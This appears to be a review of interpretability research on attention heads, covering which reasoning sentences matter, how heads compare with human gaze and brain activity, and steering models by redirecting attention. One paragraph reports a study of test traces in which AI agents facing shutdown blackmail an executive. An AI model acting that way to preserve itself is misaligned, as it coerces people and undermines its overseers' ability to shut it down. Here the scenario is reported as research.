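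JeaniceK and colleagues compared attention with each sentence's effect on the verdict and found a correlation of 0.23. They averaged over all attention instead of selecting receiver heads, and recent sentences dominated the result. Most of the decisive sentences received less attention than average. The analysis seems to use a small Qwen model, with five cases and ten runs per case, so the correlation is very uncertain.

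### Problems with suppressing attention

Later studies raise doubts about suppression as causal evidence for the attention scores. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used suppression scores to predict which earlier steps a reasoning step builds on, as annotated in the text. On competition problems solved by the model QwQ-32B, the scores did better than chance but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. Distance may also explain part of the correlation between suppression and resampling, if both measures are higher for sentences that are close together.

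Repeated words also make these links harder to interpret. JeaniceK and colleagues, who deleted sentences instead of blocking attention to them, found links between distant sentences that shared phrases such as "The prosecution says". The model may just have been copying the wording. In the base-16 problem, Bogdan and colleagues report a link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 and interpret it as part of a self-correction that finally explains the conflict. But both sentences mention leading zeros, so repetition could explain some of the link. The reasoning also remains unsettled after sentence 66, and five sentences later the trace contains a question about which answer is correct.

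Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose an alternative called AttriCoT. They remove each sentence of the problem and the trace in turn, and record how the probability of every later sentence changes. They then fit a linear model. If $y_t$ is a sentence of the trace and $z_k$ are the sentences before it, including those of the problem, then

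$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{k,t}\,\mathbf{1}[z_k \text{ is present}],$$

where $\beta_{k,t}$ is the importance of sentence $z_k$ for $y_t$. Suppression measures any shift in the predictions, including shifts between words that the model didn't write. AttriCoT measures only how likely the actual sentence is.

On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's scores were up to 15–30% better than suppression scores at identifying sentences whose removal changes the later text. AttriCoT is fitted to changes in the probability of the actual text, and this test measures the same quantity, so some of its advantage comes from the choice of test.

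### Removing the heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its receiver heads. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 mathematics problems, with different numbers of these heads removed. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
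| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads had no significant effect, whether they were receiver heads or others. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by almost ten points more than removing 512 other heads (p = 0.02), so receiver heads do matter more. But removing the other heads still lowered accuracy by 27 points, so most of the drop comes from losing a quarter of the network's heads, regardless of which ones.

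The test also provides little evidence about the heads that identify the sentences. Those were the top 16 to 64 heads, and removing twice as many did no clear harm. By contrast, removing just 32 query-focused heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at finding a hidden statement. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives a model many chances to correct its errors.

Accuracy alone can't show how the heads contribute. A more informative test would block receiver heads only from attending to the decisive sentences, and compare this with blocking them from the same number of other sentences. A small follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, instead removed the receiver heads and measured counterfactual importance again. The importance of planning sentences doubled, although it should have fallen if the heads carried those sentences' influence. But the experiment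 used only one problem and 12 runs, too few to conclude anything.

Hartman and colleagues use receiver heads to choose which sentences to delete from a model's published reasoning traces, so that competitors who train on the traces learn less. Models trained on the shortened traces did worse the more sentences were deleted. However, the method deletes sentences of doubt first, then planning, then checking, and uses the heads' attention only to rank sentences within each kind. Its success could come mostly from the kinds of sentences it removes. Deleting random sentences of the same kinds would show how much the heads contribute.

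### Ideas that return, and traces without a decisive step

Counterfactual importance can underestimate a sentence's effect, because replacing the sentence doesn't always remove its content. If the model writes the same idea a few sentences later, the original sentence looks unimportant. In a follow-up paper, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted only runs in which nothing similar appears anywhere after the cut. They also measured an idea's resilience, which is the number of times they had to resample before it stopped reappearing.

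They tested this on 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. In the scenario, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The original measure gave similar scores to all kinds of sentences. Under the stricter measure, planning sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003) and disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. A weak match between attention and the original scores could therefore be partly due to the scores, and comparing receiver heads with the stricter measure would be a fairer test.

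The choice of problems also limits the results. Bogdan and colleagues needed problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, since no sentence can change an answer that is always the same. Such problems are more likely to have decisive steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on questions of everyday ethics. When the prompt did not hint at the answer, the model's traces typically contained at least one step that lastingly changed the expected outcome by 0.1 or more. In an example where it did, the outcome was settled from the start and no step made a difference. Scores based on receiver heads would still rank some sentence in such a trace highest.

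### Steps the model can do without

A sentence can also count as important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, applied this definition to correct mathematics traces from five models. They cut off each trace at the point where it was sufficient for the answer, then kept deleting steps as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was plausible as the model's own writing.

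Deleting the least influential steps first, as estimated from the network's gradients, left 18–31% of the steps. Deleting in random order left 22–33%. The gap is small, and in one of the ten comparisons the random order left fewer steps. Many different selections of steps are apparently enough, so whether a given step counts as important depends partly on the order of deletion.

The researchers then trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell the kept steps from those with little influence on the answer. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text. When the language model processed each step without the preceding text, the probe's accuracy fell by 10–20 points, so it relied on more than a step's wording. Hidden states can't reflect later text, so they must contain some indication of a step's importance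 before the model writes the steps that use it.

The researchers made the task easier by leaving out the intermediate steps, which seemed influential at first but turned out to be removable. The labels come partly from gradients in the same network, so the probe may mainly predict those gradients. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to check for this.

The probe's accuracy also can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.22, because a sentence can have high counterfactual importance and still be removable. In the base-16 problem, the proposal to convert the number to decimal determined the answer. But once the trace contains the result, 419,430, the model could probably finish without that proposal, so the sentence would count as removable.

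## Comparing heads with human gaze and brain activity

Importance scores can also come from measuring people as they read. An eye tracker records how long a reader looks at each word, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. Unlike expert ratings, these measurements don't rely on people's judgement of what is important. Attention in language models partly agrees with gaze. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs to solve a task, and found almost no relation.

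### Reading time as a stand-in for importance

A reader's eyes rest on one word for a fraction of a second, which researchers call a fixation, and then jump to another. Adding up the fixations on word $j$ gives its total reading time $t_j$, and dividing by the total for the text gives its share:

$$h_j = \frac{t_j}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

The shares sum to one, like the importance distribution from summaries, so researchers can compare them with attention in the same way. But people also look longer at long and rare words, because these take more effort to read. For example, a reader may linger on an unfamiliar surname that doesn't matter to the story.

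*A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking, Annotations* (2022) compared gaze with the words that people marked and with importance scores from models. All three differed substantially, but gaze and the model scores had something in common that the marked words lacked, so a model's scores can match where people look even when they don't match the words people mark.

The match also varies between readers. *Every word counts* (2022) compared reading times in several languages with attention in the first layer of a multilingual BERT model. Careful reading matched attention better than fast reading, and readers with higher test scores matched it less well. Careful readers look at more of the words, and attention in BERT's first layers is also spread widely, so a closer match may come from both being spread evenly rather than from both focusing on the same important words.

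Studies are hard to compare because "attention" can refer to several quantities. A review by Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, lists comparisons that used attention from the first layer, the last layer or every layer, and others that used gradients instead.

### Attention flow

An attention weight in the last layer shows which position a token draws on, but the hidden state at that position already contains information from other words. Attention flow, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows attention back through all the layers. It treats the network as a system of pipes, with each attention weight as the capacity of one pipe, and calculates how much could flow between the output and each input word.

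Suppose the last layer gives 0.6 of its attention to "ran" and 0.4 to "aground". In the layer below, "ran" gives 0.5 to "ferry" and "aground" gives 0.9 to "ferry". The last layer's own weights give "ferry" nothing, but its attention flow is

$$\min(0.6,\,0.5) + \min(0.4,\,0.9) = 0.9.$$

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared attention flow with the reading times of 12 native English speakers. They read 48 of the sentences twice, once normally and once while looking for a specified relation, such as who founded a company. The table gives the correlations with reading time for these 48 sentences. The E-Z Reader is an older, rule-based model of eye movements.

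| Predictor of reading time | Ordinary reading | Looking for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, average attention in the last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| How rare the word is | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Attention flow matches human gaze far better than the last layer's attention weights do. Even when the best head of the last layer is chosen separately for each sentence, its weights generally still match gaze less well than flow does. But only BERT's flow predicts reading times better than word rarity, which doesn't require a network.

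Much of the match probably comes from distinguishing words like "the", which readers tend to skip, from words with more content. On film reviews, the correlation between flow and reading time was only 0.16 among both nouns and verbs, and 0.12 among names. Flow is therefore least informative about nouns and names, which score highest in summaries and so matter most when looking for content importance.

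Raw attention weights match human gaze better in the first layer than in the last. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues found that first-layer attention and attention flow both correlated strongly with gaze in German, Dutch, English and Russian. First-layer heads compare tokens before any information has passed between them, so their match with gaze must come from the words and their positions, not from what the text is about.

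All the flow scores in the table fit ordinary reading better than reading for a task, so flow does not seem to capture how people adapt their reading to a task. Training BERT on the task didn't change this. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues also gave BERT the words of a sentence one at a time, in order of importance, to see how soon it could reach the right answer. The most effective orders came from small networks trained only for the task, even though their scores matched gaze much less well than flow did.

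Attention flow is also questionable for models with a causal mask, which BERT lacks. Following attention through dozens of masked layers would probably favour early words even more than summing attention within a single layer does.

### Extracting keyphrases from heads

Keyphrases, which authors and indexers attach to scientific papers to indicate their subject, are another human measure of importance. In *Attention-Seeker*, López, Tang and Shimada (2024) tried to recover keyphrases from the attention weights of Llama 3 8B, without training on labelled examples.

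Their method first lists the noun phrases in a text as candidates. It then weights each head by how much attention its tokens give to the candidates. If $H_j$ is 1 for a token in a candidate and 0 for any other, and the text has $n$ tokens, the weight of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$R^{\ell h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a^{\ell h}_{i,j}\,H_j.$$

The method scores each phrase by the weighted attention it receives. For short texts, it then repeats the process, replacing the 1s in $H$ with the scores from the first round and ignoring attention from tokens outside the candidates. The table gives F1 scores for the top five phrases.

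| Method | Abstracts (Inspec) | Full papers (Krapivin) |
|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 27.0 | 6.0 |
| All heads, equally weighted | 34.3 | 17.4 |
| Attention-Seeker | 35.5 | 20.8 |

Attention contains information about keyphrases that TextRank misses, but choosing among heads adds little. On the abstracts, weighting the heads without the other refinements raised the score only from 34.3 to 34.4. On full papers, most of the gain came from giving more weight to the parts of a paper where attention falls on the same phrases as in its abstract.

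The heads with the highest weights are in layers 8–18 of 32, especially layers 9, 12, 14 and 15. Llama-3.1-8B's query-focused heads are in roughly the same layers. But $R$ starts out as a measure of attention to noun phrases of any kind, so the result mainly shows which heads attend to noun phrases. It is weaker evidence that these layers distinguish the central phrases from the rest.

López and colleagues also used the labels to find the best single head for each collection. They warn that some of the 1,024 heads may do well by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for head 2 in layer 12, which was best on both collections of full papers.

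### Readers choosing between two answers

Most gaze studies use single sentences or ordinary prose. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people as they judged answers to chatbot prompts. The study used 360 prompts from the OpenAssistant collection, each with two answers of contrasting quality. Participants read a prompt, then both answers, and chose the better one. Three people worked on each set of 45 prompts, and each person judged 30. The answers averaged 58 words, and readers skipped about half of them.

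The researchers used three measures for each word: the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations and the total reading time. They compared these with attention in BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions, and in models with a causal mask, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and the small Phi-1.5. They also included three reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preferences in training. For each layer, they averaged attention across the heads and added up the attention each word received, leaving out special tokens such as the start token.

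BERT and RoBERTa matched gaze most closely in the first layer. Models with a causal mask usually matched it weakly in the early layers and best in the middle and upper ones, although Phi-1.5 already matched it in the early layers. First fixation length gave the weakest correlations everywhere. Chat models had much the same profile across layers as their base models. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched gaze less well than Llama 2. The reward models matched gaze better when the prompt came before the answer in their input, which was the order in which the participants had read them.

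Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa matched gaze best overall because people also use context from both directions. A simpler explanation is that the causal mask in other models leaves the last words of an answer with almost no attention from other words, however long people look at them. The study did not correct for this.

Word length may also inflate the correlations for every model. The researchers gave each word the sum of the attention to its tokens, so the score for a word like "unbelievable", which one of the tokenisers splits into three tokens, adds up the attention to all three. People also look longer at long words, and in this data word length alone correlated with total reading time at 0.43. Averaging over a word's tokens, as Zhou and colleagues did for summaries, would remove much of the advantage that summing gives long words.

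People spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The models with a causal mask tended to match gaze better on the preferred answers, while some BERT models matched it better on the rejected ones. "Preferred" and "rejected" are the collection's original labels, and the participants' own choices agreed with those labels only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results therefore don't show that attention resembles human reading more when people like what they read.

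The preferred answers were also longer and used longer words. A model trained to predict eye movements also predicted longer reading times for the rejected answers, though the difference was smaller. That model was not trained on anyone's preferences, so part of the difference must come from the wording.

Readers' eye jumps back to earlier words are a closer human counterpart to attention weights, because both link a later word to an earlier one. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention between pairs of words to predict these jumps in 52 readers. They always tested on an article left out of the training data. In two of three pairs of models, the version also trained on images predicted the jumps slightly better than the text-only version, even though both were given only text. The two versions predicted brain scans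 equally well. The results show that attention can predict what readers do, but the researchers did not intervene on the models.

### One puzzle for people and models

Pinier and colleagues did intervene, using a puzzle in which the sequence AAABAAA continues with B because its second half repeats the first. In an earlier experiment, people had seen seven icons in such a sequence and picked the eighth from four options. The prompts for the language models used words instead. Each contained three solved examples of the same pattern with other words, followed by a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the right answer is "risk".

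Some of the eight patterns repeat a block, as in ABBCABB, which continues with C. Others run backwards from the middle, as in ABCDDCB, which continues with A. The 17 models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and came mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Their accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 87.5%. Llama-3.1-70B, which the researchers studied in most detail, scored 70.5%.

For every head in every model, the researchers calculated a brain score, a patching score and a concept score.

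The **brain score** compares the head with electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of electrical activity on the scalp. The researchers averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after each fixation. This gave one average waveform $e_p$ for each pattern $p$. Waveforms and head outputs are different kinds of data, so the comparison uses only how much the patterns differ from each other:

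$$D^{\text{brain}}_{pq} = 1 - r(e_p, e_q), \qquad D^{h}_{pq} = 1 - \bar{v}_p \cdot \bar{v}_q.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two waveforms and $\bar{v}_p$ is the head's average output for pattern $p$, after scaling each output to length one. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, and the brain score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of 28 differences. A head scores high if its outputs for two patterns are similar whenever the brain's responses to them are similar.

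The **patching score** measures the head's effect on the answer. The researchers scrambled part of every sequence in the prompt so that the pattern was lost. Then they replaced the head's output with its average output $\bar{a}_h$ from intact prompts and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{patching}(h) = \text{mean}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\,P(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\big],$$

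where $\tilde{x}$ is a scrambled prompt. If the probability of "risk" rises from 0.10 to 0.14, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt.

The **concept score** measures whether the head represents the pattern itself. It is high if the head's outputs are similar for two sequences with the same pattern, even when one uses English words and the other German words or symbols, or when only one includes multiple-choice options.

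### Brain scores and causal effects

Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores. The rank correlation across all heads of a model averaged 0.017 and ranged from −0.017 to 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in all Llama models and the base Qwen models, and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4.

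A correlation near zero could mean that one of the scores is mostly noise. The brain score is based on only 28 differences, which aren't independent. Even if the outputs of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads were unrelated to the EEG, the best head would score above 0.6 by chance. But noise in the brain score can't fully explain the near-zero correlation, because the brain scores correlate with concept scores at up to 0.33.

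To save computation, the researchers estimated the patching scores from gradients in most models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates and full patching agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads, but their complete rankings correlated at only 0.60. Apparently a few heads have large effects and most have almost none, so much of the ranking behind the correlation of 0.017 is unreliable.

Removing heads is therefore a better test. The researchers set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest accuracy loss beyond that from random removal, averaged over the 17 models. For the last two rows, the researchers ranked heads by their similarity to two attention patterns found among the most brain-aligned heads.

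| Order of removal | Largest extra loss | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Similarity to repetition heads | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Similarity to novelty heads | at most 0.3 points | – |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, about 2.4% of the total, pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Removing heads by brain score did about as much damage as removing random ones. Across all 17 models, brain-aligned heads mattered somewhat more than they did in Llama-3.1-70B. In 15 of the models, removing them did more harm than removing random heads over the first 30% of heads removed.

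The 12.8-point figure probably understates their role slightly, because removing a quarter of the heads at random already does a lot of damage and leaves less accuracy to lose. Two of the smaller Qwen models also started at only 25.0% and 29.5% accuracy, so no order of removal could lower their accuracy much. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points, because removing the heads with the highest patching scores did its damage after far fewer removals.

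Other studies have found closer links between brain alignment and performance. Pinier and colleagues cite work by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), who selected units in language models that respond to language, much as neuroscientists locate language areas in the brain. These units matched brain activity more closely than random units did and were important to the models' performance. They may support language processing in general, while the heads in the EEG comparison were selected by their response to eight patterns.

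### Heads that look where people look

The researchers also examined what the 20 most brain-aligned heads in Llama-3.1-70B attend to. Nine, which they named novelty heads, attended mostly to a symbol that occurs only once, like the B in AAABAAA. Seven, named repetition heads, attended mostly to repeated symbols. The remaining four formed a mixed group. A similar novelty pattern appeared in all 17 of the other models, and a similar repetition pattern appeared in 13 of them.

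However, the novelty pattern was about as common among all of a model's heads (46.7% resembled it, on average) as among its 20 most brain-aligned heads (44.4%). Repetition was slightly more common among the brain-aligned heads (22.6%, compared with 17.5% of all heads).

The attention of novelty heads also correlates with human gaze. The researchers measured how long people looked at each of the seven positions in each of the eight patterns (56 values). They then compared these times with the attention of the top 1% of heads of each kind. The correlation averaged 0.37 for novelty heads and −0.29 for repetition heads, and each kind's correlation had the same sign in every model.

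The correlations appear only after subtracting each position's average over the eight patterns. Without this step, the correlation for novelty heads is about −0.05. So human focus and novelty-head attention don't fall on the same positions overall, but they tend to shift in the same direction when the pattern changes.

Yet removing novelty heads did less harm than removing random ones. With 30% of heads removed, models that lost novelty heads were about 14 percentage points more accurate than models that lost random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. Random removal does more harm because it also removes heads that the answer depends on.

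A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix complicates this result. The random heads in the main test came from anywhere in the network, so the difference could be due to the layers involved. In the smaller experiment, the researchers removed 130 repetition heads from layers 16–35 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, and separately 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers:

| Heads removed | Accuracy lost |
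|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | 5.5 points |
| 130 novelty heads from similar layers | 15 points |
| 25 heads of neither kind from similar layers (average of five sets) | 3.8 points |

Here, removing novelty heads did more harm than removing repetition heads, and removing 130 novelty heads did more harm than removing the top 800 in the main test. Heads that belong to neither group seem to matter more than repetition heads in these layers, since removing 25 of them did almost as much harm as removing 130 repetition heads. Removing novelty heads may therefore have done little harm in the main test more because of where the highest-ranked ones are than because of what they attend to. Repeating the main test with random heads from the same layers would show how much of the effect remains.

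### Noticing the odd symbol and finding the answer

The B in AAABAAA stands out to anyone who scans the sequence, even if they haven't understood the pattern. To predict the next symbol, they have to notice that the second half repeats the first, work out that the next symbol is the fourth of that half, and look up the fourth symbol of the first half, which is B. A head can attend to the B just because it is rare, and its attention then looks the same as that of a head doing this lookup.

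The heads with the highest patching scores do attend to the same symbol. In the five patterns where exactly one symbol is unrepeated, that symbol is always the right answer, and attention correlated with gaze at 0.47 for novelty heads and 0.28 for the heads with the highest patching scores. In the other three patterns, the correlations fell to 0.12 and 0.00. Attention in both groups therefore tends to match human gaze when the unrepeated symbol is also the answer, but only the heads with the highest patching scores are critical for getting the answer right.

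The two groups may differ in what they copy from that position and in whether later layers use it. As with attention sinks, a head's attention has to go somewhere, and a symbol that differs from its neighbours may be an easy target. Pinier and colleagues therefore suggest that novelty heads could be a by-product of the architecture and training, but note that this doesn't explain why the heads attend to unusual symbols in particular. In models that process images, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) likewise found that attention to the region being described doesn't identify the heads responsible for other steps.

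It is also unclear whether people look at the B because it is unusual or because it is the answer. In ABCDDCB, the A is both unrepeated and the right answer, but it comes first, and neither people nor novelty heads attend to it much. This suggests that neither reason is enough alone. Sequences in which the odd symbol is not the answer would help separate the two explanations.

### From seven symbols to a document

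The experiment is good evidence that a head's similarity to human data can be a poor guide to how much the model depends on it, at least on this task. The result is harder to apply to documents. The symbol that stands out in a seven-symbol sequence is the one that occurs once, but the central words in a news story, such as "ferry", are often repeated, and a word that occurs once may be incidental. Repetition heads could therefore matter more for summaries than for puzzles. Some of the heads that mattered most in the BERT summariser studied by Li and colleagues also linked repeated words.

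The researchers also tested novelty heads on other material, but only in Llama-3.1-70B. They removed the heads during eight tasks, including predicting ordinary prose, finding a hidden statement and working out what a pronoun refers to. On seven of the tasks, this did less damage than a typical removal of random heads, and on prose the damage was within the range for random heads. None of the tasks required the model to choose what to keep from a long text, and the random heads again came from different layers.

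Redundancy is a particular problem for novelty heads because there are so many of them. If their share in Llama-3.1-70B is close to the average, the model has about 2,400, so removing the top 800 leaves about 1,600 that may do the same job. The small loss from removing those 800 shows that the model doesn't need those particular heads, but it could still need some novelty heads.

Setting outputs to zero is also a cruder intervention than replacing them with their averages, and here it affected the solved examples as well as the question. A narrower test would stop novelty heads from attending to the odd symbol without changing the rest of their attention.

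For documents, a comparable experiment would record people's eye movements as they read articles they are about to summarise. Researchers could rank a model's heads by how closely their attention matches this gaze, after correcting for word length, rarity and position. They could then remove the best-matching heads and, in a separate run, the same number of other heads from the same layers, and compare which facts stay in the model's summaries.

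## Changing what a model selects by redirecting its attention

Removing a head tests whether a model depends on it. Researchers can also keep the head and redirect its attention to different content. If the output then shifts towards that content, the head can influence what the model selects. This method works well in several kinds of model, often with fewer than a tenth of the heads. But it doesn't show that these heads determine what the model selects when their attention isn't redirected, and Zhou and colleagues have not tried it on the heads that match summary importance.

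### Hiding words from a summariser

An early version comes from Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*. They used BART, a summariser with an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. The decoder has heads that attend to the article's tokens. Cao and Wang added a mask $m_j$ to the matching scores of chosen heads:

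$$a_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_j\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } j \text{ is salient} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A masked head can attend only to salient tokens, while the other heads still have access to the whole article.

To see which heads mattered, the researchers took each article's salient words from its human-written summary. They then masked one head at a time so that it could attend only to those words, and measured ROUGE-1, the word overlap between the model's summary and the human one. The gain over spreading attention evenly across the article was largest in the top layers. Masking 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer together gave the best result. Heads there mostly attend to the word the decoder is about to copy.

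In practice there is no human summary to take the labels from, so Cao and Wang trained a second network, based on the language model RoBERTa, to tag salient words.

| Articles | ROUGE-1 without masking | ROUGE-1 with masking |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.19 | 45.54 |
| New York Times | 53.00 | 53.52 |
| New York Times, summariser trained on CNN/DailyMail | 31.11 | 34.98 |

The tagger in the last row was trained on only 10,000 New York Times articles. Masking made almost no difference on a third collection, XSum, whose summaries reuse less of the article's wording. Three judges compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the masked version more informative in 36.0% of ratings and the unmasked one in 19.3%.

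The decoder clearly follows these heads, but the tagger selected the content. The words it tagged already scored 43.70 on CNN/DailyMail, nearly as high as BART's own summaries. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how BART selects content without a tagger.

### Pointing a model at another picture

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tried a similar intervention on vision-language models, which receive an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For every head, they recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to each panel. If $A_{k,k}$ is the attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, the head's score is

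$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}.$$

This requires only ordinary runs of the model, with no training. The researchers kept the top 100 of 1,152 heads (8.7%) and called them gaze heads. The name alludes to human gaze, but they didn't use eye-tracking data to select the heads. Most of the highest-scoring heads are in layers 20–28 of 36.

They then asked the model for the main action in the strip without naming a panel. In the chosen heads, they raised the matching scores for one panel's tokens and lowered those for the other five, enough that this target panel received all of the attention to the image. Another language model judged which panel each answer described. The table covers 500 new strips, with each panel as the target once.

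| Heads redirected | Answers that describe the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 random other heads | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |
| Guessing | 16.7% |

Redirecting all the heads made the output incoherent. Redirecting only the top five gaze heads already gave 36%.

Gandikota and Bau also switched the target every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The order in which it described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets. The model still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3, whichever panel it was describing, so the numbering seems to depend on something other than the target. In ordinary photographs, the model named the object in the target region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when random heads were used. The method reached 63–73% in six other models but only 8–39% in three more.

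### Random heads and strong interventions

Later studies raise doubts about the control and about the strength of the intervention. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B four photographs in a grid and a question with four possible answers. They directed a set of heads first to the photograph with the right answer and then to a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. For heads chosen by the gaze score on comics, the difference was −0.003, which is practically zero. They also chose heads in eleven other ways, and no set clearly beat random sets from the same layers. Single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so the result of a comparison with one random set depends heavily on which set is used.

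This doesn't overturn the comic-strip result. Choosing a lettered answer is a different task from describing a panel, and in seven models gaze heads beat random heads by more than 30 points, a gap that is unlikely to come from chance in drawing the random heads. A small test by Kadir and Sonntag also suggests that some chosen sets stand out when the intervention is weaker. But the heads may be much less special outside the kind of task used to find them.

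In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) applied the method to recordings of six people speaking in turn. When asked about one of the speakers, three audio models described the right one only 6–16% of the time. Redirecting 100 heads raised this to 90.7–99.0%. Das also chose heads without audio, by giving six written passages to a text-only model (the one the audio model was built on, or a close relative) and asking about one of them. Redirecting the same heads in the audio models steered 80.8–95.0% of answers, compared with 12.5–45.0% for random heads. Some of the heads that pick out a speaker therefore probably also pick out a passage in a written document.

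The strength of the intervention affects where the extra attention comes from. Suppose a head gives a share $a_T$ of its attention to the target speaker, $a_O$ to the other speakers and $a_R$ to everything else, including the attention sink. Adding $B$ to the target's scores and subtracting it from the other speakers' gives the target

$$a'_T = \frac{a_T e^{B}}{a_T e^{B} + a_O e^{-B} + a_R}.$$

The table shows an invented head that starts with 2% on the target, 18% on the other speakers and 80% on the rest.

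| $B$ | Target | Other speakers | Prompt text and sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 2 | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| 5 | 79% | 0% | 21% |

At $B = 2$, the target gains attention at the expense of the other speakers, while at $B = 5$ most of its gain comes from the prompt and the sink. Das measured the same shift in the audio model Ultravox, where 82% of the gain came from the other speakers at $B = 2$ but only 17% at $B = 5$. Steering reached nearly its full effect at $B = 5$, so an intervention strong enough to work also disrupts whatever else the heads do with the prompt and the sink.

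### Reading is only one of the steps

Gandikota, Bau and two colleagues then examined what determines where the model's gaze heads attend. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests the model on images whose panels each contain a shape and a letter, with questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers copied internal states from one run into another with a different image and question. Suppose the star is in panel 5 of the first image, and the second question is about a heart in panel 2. If copying a head's state makes the model answer with the letter in panel 5 of the second image, the state carried the star's location rather than its letter.

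The researchers found several steps before the answer:

| Step | Where it happens | Answers moved by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Binding: match the word "star" to a panel | 16 heads, layers 15–21 | 85.9% |
| Relay: carry the location to the token before the answer | 16 heads, mostly layers 19–23 | 87.5% |
| Choice: pick the next panel if several match | Spread over layers 20–25 | – |
| Gaze: read the letter in the panel | 32 heads, layers 19–34 | 74.0% |

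The choice between matching panels doesn't depend on any small set of heads. The original gaze score would also miss the binding and relay heads. It uses only attention from the last token of the prompt, but binding happens earlier, at the word for the shape, and relay heads mainly fetch the location from that word. Measuring attention to the right panel therefore identifies the heads that read it without identifying the parts of the network that determine which panel is selected.

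The researchers copied a new location into the second run but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases, so the new location affects the answer through these heads. But when the researchers blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image in an otherwise normal run, the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time, because information about the letter had also reached tokens between the shape's name and the answer. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% of the answers intact.

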